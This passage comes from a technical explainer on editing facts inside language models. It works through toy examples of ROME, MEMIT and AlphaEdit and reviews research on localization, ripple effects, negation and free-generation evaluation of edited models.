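With (0.6, 0.8) as the only protected key, P has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Simply multiplying the ROME update by P would protect the key, but it would also move Dallas only 64 percent of the way to Ohio. AlphaEdit therefore solves for the best update within the constraint. For one fact this gives

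W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk)

Since Pk = (0.64, −0.48) and kᵀPk = 0.64, W′ has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25).

| Key | Value before | After ROME | After the projected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), protected by the projection | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), unprotected | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The protected key again produces its original output, but the output for the key that ROME left unaffected now changes. This example omits the published method's penalty on large updates. At its default strength, that penalty would stop the toy edit 39 percent of the way to its target.

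In two dimensions, protecting a second independent key would leave no direction free for an edit. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions, but Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts, whose keys together use every direction at least slightly. They therefore treat a direction as free if the protected keys barely use it, meaning its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. The proof that edits leave protected knowledge unchanged assumes the free directions are completely unused, so the protection is approximate. It also covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

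### How one edit can break a model

The denominator in ROME's formula can cause a single edit to severely damage a model's predictions on unrelated text. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about fiftyfold on a small set of ordinary texts.

The denominator and the overall size of the update are both normally around 10. For the China edit, each was off by three orders of magnitude. Benz and colleagues tried two comparison edits, placing Sri Lanka south of Australia and making Paris the capital of Germany, and neither did such damage. "China" is a single token at the start of its prompt, while "Sri Lanka" has more than one token and "Germany" came in the middle of a sentence. Earlier work had linked collapse to one-token subjects in first position.

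In 2024, Yang and others traced this problem to the code, which used the key averaged over random openings in one part of the formula and the key from the bare prompt in another. The formula derived above has the same k in the numerator and denominator, so a small denominator would normally come with a small numerator. The two keys in the code are usually similar, but a model's activations at the first token of a text are very different from those at later positions, so for "China" the keys had little in common. In the toy example, if the keys were (1, 0) and (0.001, 1), the denominator would be 0.001 and the update would be a thousand times too large.

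A corrected version, R-ROME, uses one key consistently, and it returned all of Benz and colleagues' measurements for the China edit to normal. This kind of collapse is a bug with a known fix, so it is little evidence about whether facts can be edited in principle. It does show that evaluating an edit requires checking more than the edited fact.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it repeatedly to GPT-J and found that it worked well for 10 facts but was already deteriorating at 32. Their method, MEMIT, handles all the new facts together. It gives up the exact constraint and looks for the matrix with the smallest total error on old and new keys combined:

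Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and each column of R is v\* − Wk, the change needed in the output for that key. C₀ represents the old keys, multiplied by a weight λ that the researchers choose. In the toy example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the edited key would retrieve (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. Raising λ preserves more of the model's behavior but makes the edits less reliable. Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J.

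MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. The steps are:

1. For each fact, use gradient descent to find a residual stream vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer.
2. Change layer 3 so that it supplies a sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target.
3. Run the model again, because the change has altered the keys in later layers.
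4. Change layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining gap, and continue in this way until layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

The layers thus contribute roughly equally, and none has to change much. After 10,000 false facts from CounterFact were edited into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9 percent of cases with MEMIT and 50.2 percent with ROME.

This test wrote all the facts in one batch, but updates in real use would arrive over time, which is harder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, applied MEMIT to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100 edits, and by the last round the model had almost completely collapsed. AlphaEdit, designed for this situation, adds a term that discourages changes to the keys of earlier edits. In Fang and colleagues' comparison on the same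 model, also with 2,000 edits in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable in 98.9 percent of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT. On GPT-J the two methods nearly tied, at 99.8 and 98.6 percent, so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model.

### Editors that use another network or leave the weights alone

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute their updates from explicit formulas, while MEND trains a second network to produce its updates. This network takes the gradient that fine-tuning on the new fact would use and converts it into a weight change that should generalize better and damage the model less. Once trained, it is very fast. But in Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, MEND's performance fell quickly once it made six or more edits at once, and at 10,000 edits it had almost no effect on the model's answers.

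Other editors leave the original weights unchanged and add components to the model. SERAC stores the edits outside the model. A classifier decides whether a prompt concerns one of them, and if so, a separate model answers. GRACE keeps a codebook that pairs activations from one layer with outputs. When a new activation is close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the paired output. WISE edits a copy of part of an MLP layer and sends each prompt through either the copy or the original.

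With these methods, avoiding spillover depends on deciding when an edit applies. In the toy example, a codebook entry for (1, 0) with a radius of 0.5 would not affect the key (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.89 away. But if a paraphrase about Dallas produced a key that far away, the codebook would miss it too, and the model would still answer "Texas". A larger radius would catch the paraphrase but might also catch Houston. Removing an entry does restore the original behavior exactly, which is hard to guarantee after thousands of overlapping changes to one matrix.

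In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt. Methods such as IKE do this systematically, for example by adding "Dallas is in Ohio" to a question about Dallas. Because the model processes the statement as text, the editor doesn't have to find a key or layer, or compute an update.

### What an edit costs

Meng and colleagues timed four ways of writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J. The table gives each method's time and its results on CounterFact. Before editing, GPT-J preferred the false answer in 15.2 percent of CounterFact cases.

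| Method | Preparation | Time for 10,000 edits | New answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | training the second network | 98 seconds | 15.7% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | choosing the settings | 29 minutes | 99.4% |
| MEMIT | estimating C₀ | 7.4 hours | 98.9% |
| ROME, one fact after another | estimating C | 12.3 hours | 50.2% |

ROME averages about 4.4 seconds per fact and MEMIT about 2.7. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit takes about 2 seconds. Most of MEMIT's time, 6.5 hours, went into finding the target vectors one after another. Meng and colleagues note that a better implementation could process them in parallel. Updating the matrices took the remaining 54 minutes.

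These times exclude preparation. MEND's network takes hours to days to train. MEMIT's main preparation is estimating C₀, which Gupta, Lu and colleagues cut to a few minutes. AlphaEdit computes its projection matrix once for each edited layer, and after that it takes about as long as comparable methods.

Small models need only modest amounts of memory. In GPT-2 XL, C has 6,400 × 6,400 entries and takes up about 164 megabytes at the precision Meng and colleagues used. They edited GPT-J on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes. For GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, they needed two GPUs, one to run the model and another to do the editing.

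Moving a method to a new model can also take engineering work. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of AlphaEdit's results on the original three models but found that its advantage carried over unevenly to newer ones. They attribute the uneven results to assumptions about architecture. Phi-3, for example, merges matrices that Llama 3 8B keeps separate.

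Tests of editing methods vary widely in their number of edits. The largest published test of SERAC that Meng and colleagues knew of in 2022 used 75 edits. Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with up to 3,000. Suresh and Hariharan tested it with up to 10,000 and found that its performance degraded after about 5,000. Zhang and colleagues tested up to 20,000 edits with a filter that keeps updates out of the directions most important to a weight matrix.

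### When retrieval or fine-tuning is cheaper

Retrieval probably takes less work than editing for most factual updates. A system that looks up a fact and adds it to the prompt doesn't need key statistics, an optimization step or access to the weights, and correcting a mistake means changing one database entry. But retrieval requires a search and some extra tokens every time someone needs the fact. Editing doesn't, so it could be worthwhile for a fact that the model uses constantly and that rarely changes. However, k, v\* and C all depend on the particular weights, so developers would have to repeat the edit, and the tests for side effects, with each new version of the model.

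In the table, fine-tuning was about 15 times as fast as MEMIT, but the speed comparison means little because the fine-tuned GPT-J could no longer write coherent text. Computing MEMIT's target vectors in parallel could also narrow the gap to roughly a factor of two. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the update isn't a list of facts. MEMIT needs each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and Meng and colleagues say that it doesn't cover procedures, mathematics or reasoning about space and time. New material such as a programming library or a company's writing style has no single key to edit.

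Editing is best suited to a large set of short, stable facts. Meng and colleagues tested a similar case after the US elections of November 2022, when they edited GPT-J to update who held seats in Congress and governorships. The model gave the new answer for every edited prompt and for 94 percent of paraphrases. But many of those seats were up for election again two years later, and a table of officeholders would have been easier to keep current.

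## Does finding information show how to change it?

While developing ROME, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to identify the middle MLP layers as a place to edit facts. They edited one of those layers, and the edit worked. That success doesn't by itself show that the layer stores the fact. Researchers use "localization" for three different claims about a layer, attention head or neuron, and each claim needs its own evidence.

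| Claim | Meaning for "Dallas is in Texas" | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Someone can recover "Texas" from the activations there | A simple probe works on new cities and does much worse with random labels |
| Causal | The activations there affect whether the model answers "Texas" | Patching or removing them changes the answer |
| Editable | Changing the weights there makes the model answer "Ohio" | The edit holds across phrasings and leaves other facts alone |

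A location in a model can be readable and causal but still be a poor place to edit a fact. For example, an attention head that carries "Texas" from "Dallas" to the final token may be readable and causal on the Dallas prompt. But it probably carries the states of many other cities too, so changing its weights would be a bad way to make the model place Dallas in Ohio.

### Do tracing results predict where an edit works?

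In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the step from causal to editable one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At each of nine layers, they measured the fact's tracing effect, then separately used ROME to write a false answer there. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoring activations at that layer wins back. They judged the edit by a rewrite score, where p is the probability of the false answer:

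rewrite score = (p after edit − p before edit) / (1 − p before edit)

If an edit raises "Ohio" from 0.02 to 0.95, the rewrite score is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should be positive. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone predicted 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone predicted 1.6 percent, and the two together predicted 94.8 percent.

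Much of the 94.7 percent probably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer, since its average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every other layer tested. These high scores also leave little variation for tracing to explain. However, the result held for scores on paraphrases and neighboring facts, for other editing methods, and for other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the layer predicted 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left plenty of room for tracing to add more, but it added at most 3.2 points.

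One of those tasks imitated causal tracing as closely as possible. The researchers added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing was more informative in this task than in the others, but it still added only about 3 points. Editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

A simplified example shows how an edit can work at a layer that doesn't supply the original answer. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the logit for "Texas" and layer 6 contributes nothing about Dallas's state. Restoring layer 15 in a corrupted run brings the answer back, and restoring layer 6 doesn't. But an edit to layer 6 that adds 6 to the logit for "Ohio" changes the answer, even though layer 15 still adds 4 to "Texas". Hase and colleagues propose something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens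 that some do." They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

These results don't undermine causal tracing as a measure of where activations carry information during a run. Causal tracing also helped draw attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models could differ.

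### Can a successful edit confirm a location?

Researchers often intervene at a promising location in a model and treat a change in behavior as evidence that they found the right place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed an example in which this evidence looks strong but is misleading.

The experiment used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, the researchers trained a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Steering those heads along the difference of means made the model's answers more truthful. Steering 16 random sets of 16 heads worked much worse, often with no noticeable effect.

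However, the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. A head with a poor probe is likely to have a noisy steering vector too, so the random heads may have failed because they received bad edits. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location by fine-tuning the model to prefer truthful answers, allowing changes only at the heads being tested. The 16 selected heads now did about as well as fine-tuning without that restriction, and in many cases the random sets did too.

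Sixteen heads might give an optimizer too much freedom, so another experiment edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Editing five of these matched unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five had an especially accurate probe. If editing any one of five heads can produce the behavior, success with one of them can't show that the model stores truthfulness there.

A single fact may be harder to control from arbitrary places than truthfulness, which is a broad behavior. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than on the text it writes. Still, the result considerably weakens the usual inference. It also makes a failed edit weaker evidence that a head is useless for control, since the random heads looked useless until someone found a better edit.

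### One fact, different neurons

A location might also depend on how someone asks the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that seem most responsible for an answer, using several phrasings of each fact. Their consistency score is

consistency = neurons found for at least two phrasings / neurons found for any phrasing

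If three phrasings point to neurons {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, only neuron 2 recurs, and the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

In Llama 3 8B, 77 percent of facts fell below the overlap threshold under all three localization methods tested. That share depends on where the researchers set the threshold, but overlap was low on both sides of it, averaging 0.03 for facts below and less than 0.2 for facts above.

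Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of these neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one phrasing hardly affected other phrasings, with a generalization score of 0.04, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but doubled the model's perplexity and lowered locality from 0.90 to 0.50. They conclude that these neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select which ones the model uses.

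Noisy localization could produce some of the same pattern. The erasures were also weak on the original phrasing, scoring about 0.3, so deleting neurons may just be a crude way to edit. ROME's success on paraphrases is compatible with these results, because ROME changes how a whole layer responds to the subject's name, which most paraphrases share, and doesn't need to find the neurons each phrasing uses.

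Earlier evidence suggested that the position of such neurons reveals little about facts in particular. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied the same kind of search to grammatical patterns in BERT, an older language model. Most of the neurons it found were in the top layers, where earlier researchers had found the neurons for facts.

### Tracing the model after the edit

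One response to Hase and colleagues is that researchers have been tracing the wrong model. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compare a model before and after an edit, to see which parts produce the new answer. They score each attention or MLP layer by how much its output raises the log-probability of an answer y:

C(y) = log P(y | stream with the output added) − log P(y | stream without it)

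The change in C from the unedited model to the edited one shows where support for an answer rose or fell. The researchers measured this change for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. With all four methods, middle and later attention layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one.

ROME changes a single MLP matrix and no attention weights, so the attention layers that promote its new answer are passing on a change made elsewhere. Tracing finds causal effects in edited and unedited models alike, but in an edited model those effects may be far from the edited weights.

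Cao and colleagues used the pattern to design MEGA, which steers the residual stream where attention outputs enter it, without changing the weights. On 120 CounterFact edits, MEGA averaged 0.96 on GPT-2 XL and 0.95 on Llama 2 7B over five measures, compared with 0.62 and 0.63 for ROME. Most of that lead comes from two measures of whether the model keeps the new answer when a prompt casts doubt on it. On the other three, which cover the edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated facts, MEGA averaged 0.93 on GPT-2 XL and ROME 0.89. An earlier steering method that acts only at the last layer averaged 0.93 and 0.91 over all five measures, so the gain from choosing layers by attribution looks modest.

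The researchers also moved the steering window in GPT-2 XL. Steering layers 0 to 25 scored 0.60, while the recommended layers 15 to 40 and the late layers 31 to 47 both scored 0.96. The recommended window clearly beat the late one only when they steered attention outputs alone, at 0.90 against 0.59. The attribution was therefore a good reason to avoid early layers but didn't single out one region. On RippleEdits, a harder test that includes the logical consequences of an edit, MEGA scored 0.42 on Llama 2 7B, below ROME's 0.50. The researchers also chose one window for a whole dataset, so their results don't show that attribution can pick the best layer for an individual fact.

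### Editing along a circuit

Circuits may be more useful when the edited fact is one step in a longer question. *CaKE* (2025) gives a reason why edits at fixed layers fail on such questions. Suppose an edit at layer 5 makes Houston the capital of Texas. If a user asks for the capital of Texas, the key for "Texas" is present at layer 5 and the edit takes effect. But if the user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model might not arrive at "Texas" until layer 10. Nothing at layer 5 then matches the edited key, and later layers supply "Austin" as before. The experiments fit this account. ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second step of a question than when it was the first, while WISE, which edits later layers, had more trouble with the first step.

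Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, therefore choose what to edit from a circuit for the whole question. Their method, MCircKE, works as follows:

1. Combine the original facts into one multi-step prompt, and write a matching prompt about a different subject.
2. Score every connection in the model by attribution patching with integrated gradients.
3. Keep the highest-scoring connections, 4,000 of them in GPT-2 Large.
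4. Train small low-rank updates on the new fact, but only in the weight matrices that belong to this circuit.

On a benchmark of 3,000 edits, GPT-2 Large then answered 50.4 percent of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 35.0 percent for CaKE's own method, which trains on generated multi-step examples, and 15.0 percent for ROME. The margin over CaKE was much smaller on GPT-J, at 59.3 against 56.3 percent. Zhao and colleagues also ran 1,000 cases on GPT-2 Large with the updates confined to different parts of the model:

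| Part of the model updated | Direct questions correct | Multi-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLP layers only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections, same number | 26.4% | 15.1% |

This is the best evidence here that causal localization can improve an edit, and it includes the random control that many localization studies lack. It doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked which MLP layer to change and mostly tested the model on the edited statement itself. In this study the attention layers seem to matter, since a model with only its MLP layers updated learned the new fact fairly well but couldn't use it in a longer question.

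One limitation is that the researchers find the circuit on the same kind of multi-step prompt that they later test, which gives the method information in advance about which consequences matter. They also tried only one edit at a time. They used the same training recipe for every part of the model, whereas Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at each location. Random connections might do better with a recipe that suits them. Finally, Zhao and colleagues compared the circuits from 200 cases and found that they overlapped much more than random sets of the same size. Part of what the method finds is probably general machinery for answering such questions rather than the place where the model stores a particular fact.

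### Using an edit to find features

Friedman and Song's Circuit-Diff method looks for features that appear in or disappear from an attribution graph after a MEMIT edit. When they edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, the new features included Roman antiquity and Romulus and Remus, while features for the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared.

A raw comparison of this kind counts far too many features as new, about 94 percent of those in the edited graphs over 500 edits. The researchers used prompts about unedited facts to estimate how much activations move for unrelated reasons. Discarding changes smaller than that estimate reduced the share to 14 percent.

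The researchers then tested the features in the original, unedited model. On 24 edits, activating the top 5 percent of the new features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98. Activating the same number of features chosen only for their influence in the graph raised it by 5.90. The method had no such advantage in finding features that support the old answer. Suppressing the features it selected lowered that answer's logit by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for the influence ranking, and the influence ranking did better once they applied the filter.

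Many of the features in the Eiffel Tower graph were at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, where MEMIT writes. One feature in that region appeared in 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits and had no clear meaning. Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the editing method rather than any fact, and they advise readers to discount features that recur in this way. An edit can reveal concepts connected with an answer, but it also introduces artifacts.

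### Reading an error and correcting it

Information that can be read from a model can be hard to change, even with methods that leave the weights unchanged. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They used 400 short cases, and physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged only 65 of those 144 (45 percent), but a linear probe on its layer-23 activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent.

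The researchers tried four ways to turn that information into better answers. One used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 labeled concepts that users can adjust. The other three used Qwen. The table gives each method's results at its strongest reported setting, except in the concept rows, which show the results of suppression.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
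|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Steering SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching along a direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a steering vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The steering vector did best, correcting 24 percent of the misses and disrupting 6 percent of the correct detections. This vector and the patching direction are both differences of means between detected and missed hazards, taken one layer apart, so the last two rows test nearly the same thing. The researchers built and tested the vector on the same cases, which could inflate the result. The vector did no better than a random direction at low strength and clearly better at medium strength, but the researchers ran out of computing time for the random-direction control at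 the strength in the table.

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the information inside Qwen and its output. They subtract the model's sensitivity, 45.1 percent, from the probe's AUROC, 98.2 percent, but these are different quantities. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that the model flags. AUROC measures how well a score ranks hazards above harmless cases, regardless of the cutoff for raising an alarm, so a system with a perfect AUROC could still flag nothing if its cutoff were too high. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe was right in 96 percent of cases and the model in 70 percent, a gap of 26 points.

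Even that gap may overstate how much the model encodes about hazards. Physicians wrote half the cases, and these contain 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half are real patient messages, nearly all harmless. A classifier that could only tell which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83 percent. The probe does better than that, but it may rely partly on the difference in style between the halves. A probe at the earliest layer reached 96 percent, which suggests much of the signal is closely tied to the wording.

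The count of missed hazards is also uncertain because the study detected warnings by searching for fixed phrases. It counted "call your doctor" but missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised Qwen's sensitivity to 72.9 percent, leaving 39 misses instead of 79. Some of the "corrections" may therefore be only changes in wording.

SAE steering changed none of the classifications, but this result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features, or 9 percent, were active at a time, which is very dense for a method that relies on sparsity. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the steering. But steering random features didn't change any classifications either, so the intervention may have been too weak to test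 the idea.

Other evidence supports a more modest version of their conclusion. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs, probes and two kinds of lens on four models by testing whether strengthening a simple topic internally, such as coffee or chess, made the model write about it. Lenses worked best, but success varied across topics and models. Interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to probes that learn spurious correlations and to wrong labels on SAE features. A probe that can't correct the model may still be useful for flagging errors, as Basu and colleagues suggest for theirs.

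### What a successful edit shows

If an edit to layer 6 makes a model place Dallas in Ohio, layer 6 can control the answer on the tested prompts. But the original fact may never have been stored there. Editing other layers might have worked equally well, and some may still promote "Texas", but too weakly to change the answer.

Stronger evidence that a location stores a fact would have to come from comparisons. Researchers could search equally hard for edits at other locations of the same size and check whether these do worse. They could check, as Hase and colleagues did, whether edits work best for the facts with the largest causal effect at that location. They could also damage the location and see whether the model loses the fact in every phrasing while keeping similar facts. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with random connections meets part of this standard, but it concerns circuits that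 different facts partly share.

Changing a fact doesn't require knowing where the model stores it. Testing edits at several layers on a sample of facts is a better guide to which layer to edit than tracing each fact. In their experiments, Hase and colleagues could predict an edit's success from the layer edited, but hardly at all from the tracing effect.

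## What an edit changes besides its target

Researchers usually score an edit with three tests. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, though in many studies that answer only has to become more probable than the old one. Paraphrase generalization is whether the edit also holds when the question is reworded. Locality is whether the model's answers about unrelated facts, such as which state Houston is in, stay the same.

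A model edited to place Dallas in Ohio could pass all three tests and still name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, because none of the tests covers anything that follows from the edit.

### Facts that follow from the edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of question, and five of them apply to Dallas:

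| Criterion | Example | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Composition through the new object | Capital of the state containing Dallas | Columbus |
| Composition through another subject | State containing the headquarters city of Southwest Airlines | Ohio |
| Subject aliasing | State containing "Big D" | Ohio |
| Logical generalization | Region of the US containing Dallas | The Midwest |
| Relation specificity | Founder of Dallas | John Neely Bryan, as before |

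The sixth kind covers relations with several correct answers, such as siblings, where adding one shouldn't remove the others.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged only 38 to 66 percent accuracy. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. When ROME failed on this model, the model gave its original answer in only about a fifth of the sampled cases. More often it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer.

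Counting only successful edits also makes methods hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the benchmark with 100 edits, but the averages included between 18 and 99 of them, depending on the condition.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions that require combining two to four facts. GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of them correctly before editing. After ROME edits, it recalled 88 percent of the new facts but answered 7.4 percent of the chained questions, and MEMIT did no better. Letting the model write out its steps raised ROME's figure to 19.9 percent, half of what the unedited model scored when it did the same.

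Shi (2026) points out in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that such averages mix two kinds of question. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If an edit has made Houston the capital of Texas, the answer is "Houston", the word the edit trained the model to produce. If an edit has instead moved Dallas to Ohio, the model must use "Ohio" to reach "Columbus", which the edit never mentioned. In Shi's tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, models edited by ordinary fine-tuning answered 81 to 89 percent of the first kind correctly and about 30 percent of the second.

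The edited models recalled 97 to 100 percent of the new facts and most of the facts needed for the second step. Before editing, they had combined their own facts correctly in 51 to 54 percent of cases. In a quarter to a half of the errors, the edited model gave the intermediate answer (the "bridge") instead of the final one, as if it answered "Ohio" when asked for the state's capital.

Shi traced the failure to the activation at the end of the bridge phrase, such as "the state containing Dallas". In the unedited model, later tokens start reading this activation in the middle layers. At the layer where they stop reading it, the fine-tuned model's activation was still closer to the old entity than to the new one in 62 percent of cases. Shi then replaced it with the activation that the model computes for the new entity in a neutral sentence ("This is about Ohio"). In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised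 accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from between 21 and 28 percent to about 54 percent, so the model could still carry out the second step when it had the right input.

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, therefore adds a term to the fine-tuning loss:

L_read = ‖h(bridge) − e(new entity)‖² / ‖e(new entity)‖²

Here h is the activation at the bridge phrase in the edited model, and e is the unedited model's activation for the new entity in the neutral sentence. A similar term limits changes to the activations for a few other subjects. Accuracy on bridge questions rose to between 62 and 71 percent, compared with 27 to 34 percent for CaKE. This is the best result so far on the Columbus test. However, Qwen2.5 still lost about a third of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation. Shi also mostly trained a separate small update for each test case, so the results provide little evidence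 about writing thousands of facts into one model.

A weight edit can improve accuracy even when the fact is already in the prompt. In *TASK Memory* (2026), text notes alone gave 69.0 percent accuracy on multi-step questions, and adding a weight edit raised this to 76.8 percent.

### Testing edits with negation

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models take account of the word "not". They combined positive and negated edits with positive and negated prompts, across nine editing methods, two models and four datasets. The table gives MEMIT's results on Llama 3 8B, using Dallas as an example in place of the actual facts. Each figure is the share of cases in which the model answered "Ohio".

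| Edit | Prompt | CounterFact | WikiCounterfact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas is in Ohio | Dallas is in | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| Dallas is in Ohio | Dallas is not in | 69.4% | 6.2% |
| Dallas is not in Ohio | Dallas is not in | 97.8% | 73.7% |
| Dallas is not in Ohio | Dallas is in | 81.5% | 43.6% |

When the edit and the prompt disagree, "Ohio" is the wrong answer, but on CounterFact the edited model gave the edit's answer most of the time. Liu and colleagues infer that the edit builds a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Ohio" that largely ignores the words in between. They compare editing to adversarial attacks, which make a small, meaningless change to an input to force a chosen output. Editing methods also search for a small change that forces an output, and their objective includes no training on when "Ohio" is the wrong answer.

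A similar problem appeared when models had to judge whether the edited statement was true or false. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT on CounterFact, completed 93.4 percent of the edited sentences correctly but judged only 37.3 percent of the statements correctly.

The shortcut explanation is plausible, but other causes could contribute. The activation at "Dallas", where these editors act, is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so later layers have to handle the negation, as they do in an unedited model. If an unedited model often completes "Dallas is not in" with "Texas", the edit did not introduce that weakness, so the edited model's error rate should be compared with the unedited model's. Each model had also received 2,000 edits, which could have caused general damage that lowered its true-or-false scores. On WikiCounterfact, all nine methods kept wrong answers to the negated prompt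 at or below about 8 percent in Llama 3 after a positive edit, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that every method failed everywhere.

### Free generation and models that reason

Many published scores come from teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer when checking each later one. Suppose an edit is meant to move Dallas to New Mexico, but the model would still answer "Texas" on its own. Under teacher forcing, it fails on "New", but the tester then supplies "New" and checks whether the model predicts "Mexico". If it does, the model scores 50 percent even though its own answer would be wrong.

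*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of test with ordinary question answering, in which the model writes freely and another model grades the answer. On questions from three standard datasets, the average success rate of single edits fell from about 96 percent to 39 percent under question answering.

Teacher forcing accounted for only part of the fall. With a bare question as the prompt, letting Llama 3 8B generate its own tokens lowered ROME's score from 98.5 to 96.7 percent. Letting the output run past the length of the correct answer lowered ROME's score much more, from 95.4 to 47.8 percent. Edited models often gave the right name and then repeated it endlessly or added something false. Some of these errors are failures to stop rather than to learn the fact, though a user would have to deal with either.

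Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunities to return to the old fact. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and judged its freely generated output. After single edits, ROME succeeded on 36 percent of the edited questions and AlphaEdit on 43 percent, while a simple retrieval method reached 85 percent. In some cases the edited model produced the right next token but then returned to the outdated fact in its reasoning.

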